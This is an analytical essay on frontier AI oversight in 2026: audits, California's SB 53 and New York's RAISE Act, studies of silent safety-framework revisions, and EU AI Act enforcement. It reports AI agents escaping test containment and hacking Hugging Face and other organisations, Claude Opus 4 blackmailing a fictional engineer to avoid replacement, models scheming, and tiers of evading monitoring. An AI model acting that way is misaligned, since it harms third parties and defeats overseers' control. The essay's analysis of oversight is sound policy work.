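The White House accord's six signatories have until the end of December 2026 to hire auditors. The minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so some auditors may start work before they know what controls to check. Anthropic describes the pledge as one to work with "auditors or evaluators", so a company could choose a research group such as METR or a more conventional firm. It is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI presents its pilots as fulfilling the accord. ABC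 News reports that the administration has not explained how it will monitor any of this.

### Can auditors do more than check paperwork?

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that audits need both agreed standards and deep access to confidential information. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. A model can perform well in a test even if the company protects its parameters poorly.

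They propose four levels of assurance to show how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 matches the best current practice and would be the starting point for frontier AI. Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, requires auditors to see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Findings would lapse when the conditions behind them changed, for example after a major update to the model. A new body would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

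Several of the paper's many authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably get more work if companies adopted the paper's proposals. These authors also have a good idea, from experience, of what current access leaves out.

Brundage and colleagues themselves warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". An auditor can quickly confirm that a policy exists, a manager signed it and a test took place on the right date. Judging whether the testers tried hard enough takes rarer skills, and without an agreed standard, the company can dispute the auditor's judgment. Even in cybersecurity, where standards are much more mature, certified firms have suffered serious breaches.

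Detailed standards could reduce this problem but freeze audit methods in place. Brundage and colleagues try to avoid that by standardizing the audit process but letting auditors choose their methods. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, thinks evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. So far, standards for evaluators' working conditions seem easier to agree on than standards for the tests. Transluce, for example, will describe the conditions of its pilot using a published standard called AEF-1.

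### What voluntary testers can demand

Evaluators who depend on an invitation can ask for more time or access but can't insist on it. They apply pressure mainly through publicity. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can also take disagreements to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its full findings. But an evaluator that criticises a company too harshly may not be invited back, and there is no public record of the concessions evaluators made before signing.

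Developers have several reasons to take part. OpenAI and Anthropic value the institutes' knowledge of national security, which few companies can match. A company is also much better off learning of a flaw from a friendly tester than from a criminal. Cooperating may also help developers influence regulation. OpenAI wants the federal government to lead testing of the most advanced models, strengthen the American centre, and replace separate state rules with a single national system.

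The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, suggests that with only about five frontier developers to assess, governments could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. To take on that role, the American centre would need far more money, a permanent director and legal authority like that of the EU's AI Office.

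## Do laws that only require disclosure change developers' methods?

Government testers and auditors need access to a developer's models and staff. The disclosure laws of California and New York are meant to work without that access, because they rely on other people to react to what developers publish and report.

### What the two laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework on ten topics. The topics include how the developer sets danger thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of using its models internally. When it releases a new model, the developer must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and outsiders' role in them. The report can be part of a system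 card, which the leading developers were already publishing.

The final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats most of SB 53 almost word for word. The governor had signed a different text and then negotiated this replacement, which became final in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

| Duty | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
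|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Describe how the company approaches ten topics | Describe "in detail" how it handles the same ten |
| Material change to the framework | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days | The same |
| Critical safety incident | Report within 15 days of discovery | Report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened |
| Imminent danger to life | Tell a suitable authority within 24 hours | The same |
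| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who receives reports | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which developers pay for |

Both laws make it an offence to mislead the public about catastrophic risk and let the attorney general fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. But neither sets a level of safety that developers must meet. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that the state's bill set no particular standards for the disclosures and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage the risks.

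Suppose one company promises to run the university team's cyberattack test 100 times and to withhold any model that succeeds in half the attempts. Another promises to ask its model forty multiple-choice questions about hacking. Each can comply by keeping its promise, but the first company takes the greater legal risk, because an outsider could easily tell if it ran the test only 60 times. This gives lawyers the same reason to prefer vague promises that they have when citing NIST guidance, although New York's demand for detail may limit how vague the promises can be.

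The fines are small for large developers, which have yearly revenue above $500 million. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of that. Verification is also weak. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 does help whistleblowers by protecting employees responsible for managing these risks from retaliation and requiring large developers to give them an anonymous channel for raising concerns.

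The incident rules are narrower than they sound. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it kills or injures someone, and other harm counts if it results from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. An attack like the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face might cause no harm of either kind. The developer would then have to report it only if the model had deceived the developer to get around controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI, which had previously opposed the law, asked the state to toughen it a month after the hack.

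SB 53 may add most through its reporting rule on developers' internal use of their models. Developers must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. To write a credible summary, a company needs some way to test whether a model could evade the monitoring around it. However, because the summaries are confidential, only officials can judge how good the tests were.

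### How publication could improve a test

Suppose a developer reports in its system card that its model took over a mock network in one attempt out of ten. For this disclosure to lead to better testing, somebody has to read the card and notice that ten attempts are too few, or that the testers gave the model poor tools. That person, or someone they can persuade, must also have some power over the company, such as a large contract or the right to sue. Finally, the developer has to respond by testing better rather than by publishing less.

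*Full Disclosure* (2007), a study of transparency policies by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, describes a similar chain and finds that disclosure works best when the information fits into decisions people already make and the company can see how those people react. System cards do badly on both counts. They can run to more than a hundred pages, most users never open them, and a company that loses a customer will rarely know whether a weak evaluation was the reason.

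### Restaurants, heart surgeons and clinical trials

Restaurant hygiene grades, for years the standard example of disclosure that worked, meet these conditions much better. In January 1998 Los Angeles County began issuing letter grades for restaurants to display at the entrance, where customers could use them without effort. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie compared the county with the rest of California in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003). Inspection scores rose, customers began to favour cleaner restaurants, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20 percent.

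Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader reanalysed the health result in 2019 with more hospital data and new data on reported illnesses. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the grades began, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. The original method also found the same "effect" in other Southern Californian counties, none of which had changed their grading. Restaurants may still have become cleaner, but the evidence that the grades reduced illness is now weak.

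Surgeons responded to disclosure, though partly in a harmful way. Around 1990, New York State began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. The adjusted rate fell from 4.17 percent in 1989 to 2.45 percent in 1992. Massachusetts, which published no such figures, had a comparable fall in the early 1990s, so publication may explain only part of New York's improvement.

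*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove et al., 2003) compared elderly heart patients in New York and Pennsylvania, which published report cards, with those in other states. After the report cards appeared, surgeons operated on healthier patients, and outcomes for sicker patients got worse. In an earlier Pennsylvania survey, 63 percent of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients. Few patients used the information. In another Pennsylvania survey, only 12 percent of bypass patients had known about the report card before their operation.

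An AI developer can improve its published results more easily than a surgeon, who has to turn away a patient. The developer can put less effort into elicitation, which means drawing out what the model is capable of. If the model then fails the cyberattack test, the system card looks reassuring. Disclosure helps only if the company also has to report how much effort it put into elicitation, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act specifies.

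Clinical trial registration is a more hopeful comparison, because it changed how researchers could present their results. Researchers who measure ten outcomes and pick one afterwards can often find an apparent success. Registration makes them name the main outcome in advance. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, when the ClinicalTrials.gov register opened, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, 2 (8 percent) did.

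The drop is striking, but registration may not have caused it. The sample is small and comes from a single funder, and better standard care may have made it harder for new treatments to show a benefit. Still, registration is a plausible cause because it removes a specific way of making results look better than they are. A safety framework could do the same by committing a developer to a test and a threshold before the developer sees how the model performs.

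Compliance with the trial rules was poor even when the law allowed penalties. US law requires many trials to post their results on the register within a year of completion, with fines of over $10,000 a day. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials that were due to report. About 41 percent had posted results on time, and about 64 percent had posted them either on time or late. The government had not yet fined anyone.

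### How much developers disclose

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which researchers at Stanford and other universities produce, scores AI companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in December 2025. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release.

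Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added companies and replaced some indicators with harder ones. The third edition came out just before SB 53 took effect, so it provides a baseline for the law but can't show its effect. The fall does suggest that public pressure alone had not kept companies transparent.

The index records whether a company discloses something, but not whether readers find out when the company changes a promise. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured this for safety frameworks. Zhu, at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every framework version he could retrieve from the twelve developers that published one after the 2024 Seoul summit, and any explanations the companies published for their revisions. He then compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, tracing 710 commitments from the older text to the newer one.

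A change counts as material if it affects what a commitment covers, who must act, how strongly it binds the company, when it applies, what the company will disclose or what follows from a result. The question is whether someone who read only the company's own account would learn about that change. Suppose a company revises four promises about the university team's test:

| Old promise | New promise | The company's account | Zhu's category |
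|---|---|---|---|
| Run the test before every release | Run it before major releases | "We now run this test only before major releases" | Announced |
| Make 100 attempts | Make 20 attempts | "We updated our testing procedures" | Partly announced |
| An outside laboratory will repeat the test | An outside laboratory may repeat it | No mention | Silent |
| Delay release if the model succeeds in half its attempts | Delay release if it succeeds in a third | No mention | Silent |

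The strict rate counts both partly announced and silent changes, so here it is 3 out of 4, or 75 percent. The lenient rate counts only silent changes, so it is 50 percent. The last change counts as silent even though it makes the company's promise stricter.

Eight of the real pairs came with some account of the revision. They contained 392 material changes, of which 64 percent counted as unannounced under the strict measure (95 percent confidence interval 59 to 69 percent) and 30 percent under the lenient one (26 to 35 percent). The other four pairs were all from xAI, which published no account of its changes.

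Across all twelve pairs, Zhu classified 230 of 306 changes to existing commitments, or 75 percent, as weakening a commitment, removing it or moving it to another document. The frameworks also added 173 entirely new commitments. When these are included, weakened, removed and relocated commitments make up about 48 percent of all material changes. By the strict measure, companies did not announce 70 percent of weakenings, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings.

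Some of the lost detail concerned testing methods. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold for automated AI research partly by an example, a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress. The new version referred only to "historical rates", while the announcement described the company's capability levels as "sharpened". OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside research and government access. The next version kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and the company's twelve-item changelog did not include the change.

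Long explanations didn't seem to help much. Companies that listed more individual changes tended to leave fewer unannounced, though eight pairs are too few to be confident of this. The most informative account was a *redline*, a copy of the document with every edit marked. Only Anthropic published redlines, but not for its largest revision, the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. By the strict measure, 58 of the 86 material changes in that revision were unannounced.

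SB 53 requires developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, and the EU Code requires a changelog describing how and why the framework changed. A company can probably satisfy either requirement with a general statement such as "we made our safeguards less prescriptive". Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction. This would take little work, and it would make it easier to enforce developers' duty to follow their own frameworks, because an official could see which promises applied on the day of a release.

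Zhu was the only person who coded the changes. A Claude model helped with the first round of coding, and other runs and versions of Claude did the reliability checks. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study, so a check by people or by another company's model would be particularly useful. Two of the models that rechecked a sample agreed with Zhu on whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent at only about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were about the line between announced and partly announced, so the lenient figure is more secure than the strict one. The rechecks also found that most changes were weakenings.

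Zhu also did not measure what engineers did. A company might delete a promise to run an old test because it now runs a better one. The strict rate was 60 percent in the three pairs completed before SB 53 took effect and 67 percent in the five completed afterwards. There are too few revisions to conclude that the law made accounts worse, but there is no sign yet that it made them better.

### Separate documents for legal compliance

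Some developers have responded to the new rules by writing a second framework. In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements. It covers cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and describes how the company tests models and protects their parameters. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy remains its voluntary policy and may go beyond the law or differ from it.

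OpenAI (2026) followed in May with a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices meet California's law and the EU Code. Its older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes internal practices that the law doesn't require.

On one reading, the compliance document keeps a company's basic commitments in force while the company experiments with its voluntary policy. Anthropic argues that SB 53 ensures developers' transparency practices "can't be abandoned quietly" as competition intensifies. Moving a promise into the compliance document could also strengthen it, because breaking it could then lead to a fine. Zhu found that Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits in this way in the third version of its voluntary policy, and that the announcement did not mention the move. He counts such moves as weakenings, but his total is still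 75 percent without them.

The less favourable reading is that lawyers can keep the binding compliance framework modest while the company makes its more ambitious promises in a voluntary policy, which the state can't enforce. The two documents might also describe different tests, leaving readers unsure which ones influence a release. If the university team's test appeared only in the voluntary policy, the company could stop running it without breaching the framework.

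The law may not separate frameworks from voluntary policies so cleanly. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and the voluntary policies also seem to fit that definition. A court might therefore consider what a document does, whatever its title. The ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk, including in a voluntary policy. A company that claimed to run a test it had abandoned could be liable, unless the claim was reasonable and made in good faith.

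So far, disclosure laws seem to set a real but low minimum standard, because a developer can lower its own requirements if it explains why. Even the history of the binding document can be hard to check. According to Zhu, Anthropic's compliance framework went through four versions by July 2026 and has a detailed changelog, but the three earlier texts are no longer on the site that hosts it, so readers can't check the changelog against them.

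### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of developers' duty to follow their own frameworks came five weeks after SB 53 took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the company's first launch treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required a model at this level to have extra safeguards against misalignment, such as deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

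The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' promises, alleged that OpenAI broke California law by releasing the model without these safeguards. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work by itself for extended periods. It considered the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified its intention in the system card. Its tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group had found no long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, so in its view the safeguards didn't apply.

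The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not be sure of this, because an earlier, less capable model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if a company finds its own rules unclear, it should clarify them before a release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, thought the original wording was clear.

OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The legal question therefore depended partly on the quality of an evaluation method, for which SB 53 sets no standard. If a company may interpret an ambiguous rule and also choose the test that decides whether the rule applies, outsiders will find it hard to prove a violation. SB 53's good-faith exception for misleading statements could protect the company further, but it does not cover breaking the framework itself.

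Disclosure allowed an outside group to compare the framework with the system card and force OpenAI to explain its interpretation in public. But the group could not sue under SB 53, because only the attorney general can seek the fine. In February his office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and by early December no court had ruled on the allegation. OpenAI published its separate compliance document in May, three months after the dispute began. There is no evidence that the dispute prompted it. A future complaint would also have to establish whether OpenAI had to follow the framework or the compliance document.

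After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts again questioned whether the company had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards, this time for large-scale internal use. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued OpenAI in November.

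The front page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office cites the state's laws on unfair competition and nuisance, which are far older than SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control, then missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies and has admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. The court has not yet decided the case.

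OpenAI's published assurances are central to the state's argument because officials can compare them with what happened in July. But the state has had difficulty getting information about what happened. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI answered its subpoenas largely with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If the court orders OpenAI to change how it contains and monitors models during testing, the lawsuit will have affected the company's methods more directly than any disclosure SB 53 requires.

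## What has changed in developers' practice since the EU obligations took effect?

European officials are examining the July 2026 hack that led California to sue OpenAI, along with similar incidents at Anthropic. They could not have fined either company before August 2026, although the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for a year by then. Most of the public evidence about the Act's effect therefore dates from before officials could fine developers.

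### From cooperation to formal questions

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, about three weeks after the Code's publication. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, describes the AI Office's supervision over the following year as very cooperative. The office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies and appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to advise on testing models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

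The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In July, OpenAI's models had broken out of their environment and hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models broke into three other organisations during tests.

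Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In November it asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The companies had answered by 24 November. A Commission spokesman declined to say how many incidents there had been, according to a Taiwanese news report (黃, 2026, *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家*). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

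It may struggle to do so, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, an Irish lawyer quoted by 黃, thinks the exemption clearly covers these incidents. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Act can apply once a model escapes and affects the European market, since Hugging Face has European customers. The Commission could also treat the escapes as evidence that the companies had assessed their models' risks badly. If Scannell is right, the Act gives developers much less reason to improve how they contain models during tests.

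### Too few people, too slowly?

In June 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the enforcement powers began, as Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported. The office was adding 38 people, according to ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). But in late September the New York Times still put the safety unit at about 40, so the new staff may not have arrived yet or may work on other parts of the Act. Pour Demain, a policy group, recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

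The Code's drafters expected its safety chapter to apply to between 5 and 15 companies. Forty people would mean roughly three to eight per company, which is probably enough to read its model reports and ask good questions, but not to repeat many of its tests.

Politicians who support the Act have also complained. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted (Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's work on the Act, objected that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company's blog post, according to a Chinese business newspaper (高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups and several researchers warned that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check information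 such as evaluation results and the computing power a developer used.

### What an effect would look like

If the EU rules changed developers' practice, the changes should appear after the rules took effect, be larger among companies that signed the Code, and mostly concern the four risks the Code names. A company that first tested for manipulation in late 2025 would fit this pattern, but one that improved its tests of biological risk in 2024 would not, because it did so before the rules took effect.

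Each of these comparisons can mislead. Developers saw drafts of the Code from November 2024, so some may have acted early, much as carmakers fitted stability control ahead of the American mandate. Companies that already tested their models thoroughly had less to lose by signing. The Code covers risks that researchers were already worried about, so those risks might have received more attention anyway.

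The best evidence of how developers' practice has changed is confidential. Developers send their full frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, while the public sees only summaries, voluntary policies and system cards.

### Harmful manipulation

Of the four risks, manipulation allows the clearest comparison because California's and New York's laws do not name it, and most developers' frameworks did not cover it. The state laws cover severe harm from weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape control. The table compares three developers that signed the Code.

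| Developer | Before the final Code (July 2025) | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | No threshold for manipulation in its February 2025 framework | Added a threshold in September 2025 and reported a test in November |
| OpenAI | Tracked persuasion from December 2023 but dropped it in April 2025 | Listed manipulation in May 2026, without risk tiers or a specified test |
| Anthropic | No manipulation category in its Responsible Scaling Policy | Still none in the February 2026 version |

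Two months after the Code, Google DeepMind added a threshold to its framework for models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that the addition directly matches the Code's list of risks. Google already had researchers studying how models manipulate people, which helps explain why it could soon publish a test result for Gemini 3 Pro. The Code probably influenced what the company put in its framework and when, but the test method came from earlier research.

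OpenAI's first framework treated persuasion as one of four main risks, and its system cards reported persuasion tests, such as whether a model's arguments were more convincing than those of people on an internet debating forum. The company removed the category three months before the final Code was published and planned to address persuasion through its usage policies and investigations of misuse.

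OpenAI again covers manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the compliance document of May 2026. It took much of the wording from the Code, including the phrase "strategic distortion of human behavior". But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and does not yet estimate the probability and severity of harm, as it does for the other three named risks. Where the other risks have tables of tiers, manipulation has one paragraph without tiers.

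The Code requires measurable tiers for all four risks. The document is OpenAI's public summary of the framework it must give the AI Office, so the full version could contain tiers that the summary omits, though nothing in the summary suggests that it does.

OpenAI prefers to monitor how people use a released model, because it thinks this may address manipulation better than testing before release. There is a reasonable case for this. A test with a few hundred paid volunteers might show that a model can change opinions about a minor policy, but not whether a government could use it to change votes in an election through thousands of fake accounts. Monitoring could detect those accounts. However, it cannot inform the decision to release the model, and it cannot protect people from a model that anyone can download and run privately.

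OpenAI's document shows that a company can include a risk in its framework before it has a method for testing it. The Code names manipulation as a risk, so the company needs a section about it. Its staff can copy the definition quickly, but designing a test that predicts real manipulation may take years. OpenAI is honest in calling its work "exploratory". The section still has some value, because an official can ask what that work has found. But a count of the risks that frameworks mention would show the same improvement at OpenAI as at Google DeepMind, which had reported a test.

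### Loss of control

Developers added loss of control to their documents earlier and with more research behind it. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 already discussed models that might deceive their overseers. In September the company added models that might interfere with people's ability to "direct, modify or shut down" their operations, wording that closely follows the Code's definition. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers added sections on misalignment or autonomous replication in 2025.

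OpenAI's definition combines phrases from the Code and California's SB 53. It begins with the Code's wording, an inability to "direct, modify, or shut down" a model, and then adds SB 53's list of acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them. The shared wording is unusually direct evidence that both texts influenced the document.

The methods are less settled. OpenAI defines three tiers of capability:

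- At tier 1, a model can deceive people only in narrow situations that testers set up.
- At tier 2, it can reliably avoid detection by many kinds of tests, including monitoring of its chain of thought.
- At tier 3, it can work by itself for long periods, and monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading control.

The higher tiers are hard to test for because a model that can hide its abilities may get the same result as one that lacks them. OpenAI also calls these tiers exploratory, except for the risk of models improving themselves.

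Developers already tested for related behaviour before the EU duties applied. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, described tests in which the model sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid replacement. By March 2026 the company had a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which METR reviewed. The later work was substantially deeper, but Anthropic would have had good reason to do it without the Code. The company and outside researchers had been studying sabotage by models since at least 2024, and models were becoming able to do much longer tasks without supervision.

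OpenAI published its tiers two months before its models hacked Hugging Face during tests. The document included the risk, but the company still lacked reliable containment. The document may not have covered those tests, because it applies mainly to models released outside the company and only "in some cases" to internal ones.

### External evaluation

Outside testing also began well before the Code, when METR tested OpenAI and Anthropic models in 2023. Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it because it schemed and deceived too often. Anthropic released a later version and published Apollo's advice in the model's system card.

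The clearest change by late 2026 was in how much access developers gave external evaluators. Six METR evaluators had equipment and access similar to those of Anthropic's employees, and OpenAI had announced pilots with four groups. These arrangements followed the July hacks, the AI Office's August questions about external evaluation, and the White House accord of 29 September. OpenAI presents its pilots as fulfilling the accord. Because all three plausible causes occurred within three months, it is almost impossible to isolate the EU's contribution.

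The companies' policies commit them to less outside scrutiny than the pilots provided. Under its framework, OpenAI treats outside tests as additional evidence when judging whether a model has reached a threshold, and it uses recommendations from outside experts "as available and appropriate". Anthropic's February 2026 policy requires an independent review of a risk report only if the model is extremely capable and the company has significantly redacted the report, according to Williams and Freund. But the Code makes outside testing the default for new models, with exceptions. The companies may well meet this standard in their confidential reports, but readers can't check.

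### Did signatories change more?

The 2025 transparency index found that companies that had signed the Code, including xAI, which signed only part of it, scored 11.2 points higher out of 100 than the five that had not. Most of the difference came from disclosures about how people may use the companies' models. Without IBM's exceptionally high score, the gap would shrink to about 4 points.

*MÖVE* (2026), a later German benchmark of language models for public authorities, found almost no difference in transparency between signatories and other companies. It scored 39 models, and those from signatories averaged 27.6 while the others averaged 26.3. Signatories scored higher on use and deployment (63.0 against 46.8 percent) but lower on computing power and energy (5.6 against 16.7 percent), probably because more of the other companies' models were free to download and came with technical details.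 Both studies measured transparency in general, so they cannot show which companies tested their models better for severe risks. Neither shows how much of the gap already existed before the Code.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which grades companies on areas such as risk assessment and safety frameworks, came out in July and December 2025, before and after the duties began. Anthropic received a C+ both times, OpenAI rose from C to C+, and Google DeepMind rose from C– to C. DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies that had not signed the Code, improved most, from F to D, though they had more room to improve and the institute had changed some of its questions. Four months after the duties began, the gap in grades between signatories and the other companies had not widened.

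Companies also seem to have added the four risks that the Code names more readily than they looked for others, even though the Code instructs them to look beyond those four. The 2026 safety report found that only a minority of frameworks covered harms such as large-scale discrimination or child sexual exploitation.

### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

The most detailed scoring of frameworks comes from SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores twelve companies on 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each score comes with reasons and suggestions for improvement.

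Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice among the twelve companies on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

| Area | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risks, such as safeguards | 21% | 54% |
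| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% |

Combining best practices would help most with governance. One explanation Stelling and colleagues offer is that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while methods for analysing AI risks are still under development. For example, a company can appoint a chief risk officer quickly, but it can't adopt a reliable test for deception unless someone has developed one. Similarly, they found that when companies addressed loss of control, they typically described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would use.

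Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most scored near zero on committing to look for unknown risks. The Code addresses both subjects, so future scores on them would measure its effect better than the overall total would. The current scores come from a single assessment and cannot show what the Code changed.

The scores also cannot show what happens inside a company. A developer that promises to run the university team's cyberattack test before every release, but skips it whenever a launch is late, would score better than one that runs the test every week and never mentions it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also acknowledge that they checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that scoring involves judgment. SaferAI helped develop the ideal against which it scored the companies, and one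 of the paper's authors, Henry Papadatos, gave feedback on the Code. A company that managed risks well in some other way might score poorly.

### Anthropic withdraws a promise

Not all changes since the duties began have strengthened developers' public commitments. The most prominent exception is Anthropic's policy of 24 February 2026. The company had promised not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The new version removes that wording and the promise to pause that it implied.

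Anthropic's main reason was that the total risk depends on every frontier developer. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, less careful companies could take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also argued that the old rules discouraged it from admitting that a model had reached a dangerous level. The promise had always been weaker than many people thought, because a footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was moving ahead without similar ones.

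Anthropic's new policy turns some of the old commitments into recommendations for the whole industry, including security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model's parameters. The company kept the safeguards it already had and promised to make a serious effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if the cost was comparable. It also published a list of safety goals that it does not treat as binding. Its new Risk Reports cover some models that only its staff use and explain why the company decided to proceed.

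Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's change at first but came to think that honesty about the company's limits was better than a promise it would not keep. They still worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency. Their argument is persuasive if Anthropic would never have paused, but if there was a real chance that it would have, the change removed one of the few public commitments that could have stopped a dangerous release.

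Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". The EU duties had begun six months earlier, and nobody could enforce them for another six. A law that applies to every company selling models in Europe should reduce the problem Anthropic described, because careful companies would lose less to careless ones, but Anthropic evidently did not expect the EU duties to restrain its rivals enough.

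The change may matter less in Europe. As a signatory of the Code, Anthropic has agreed not to proceed with a model if it finds the systemic risks unacceptable. But the company sets its own standard of acceptable risk, and its new policy allows it to continue even if it concludes in a Risk Report that the risk from the whole industry is too high. The AI Office may eventually have to decide how far continuing after such a conclusion is compatible with the Code.

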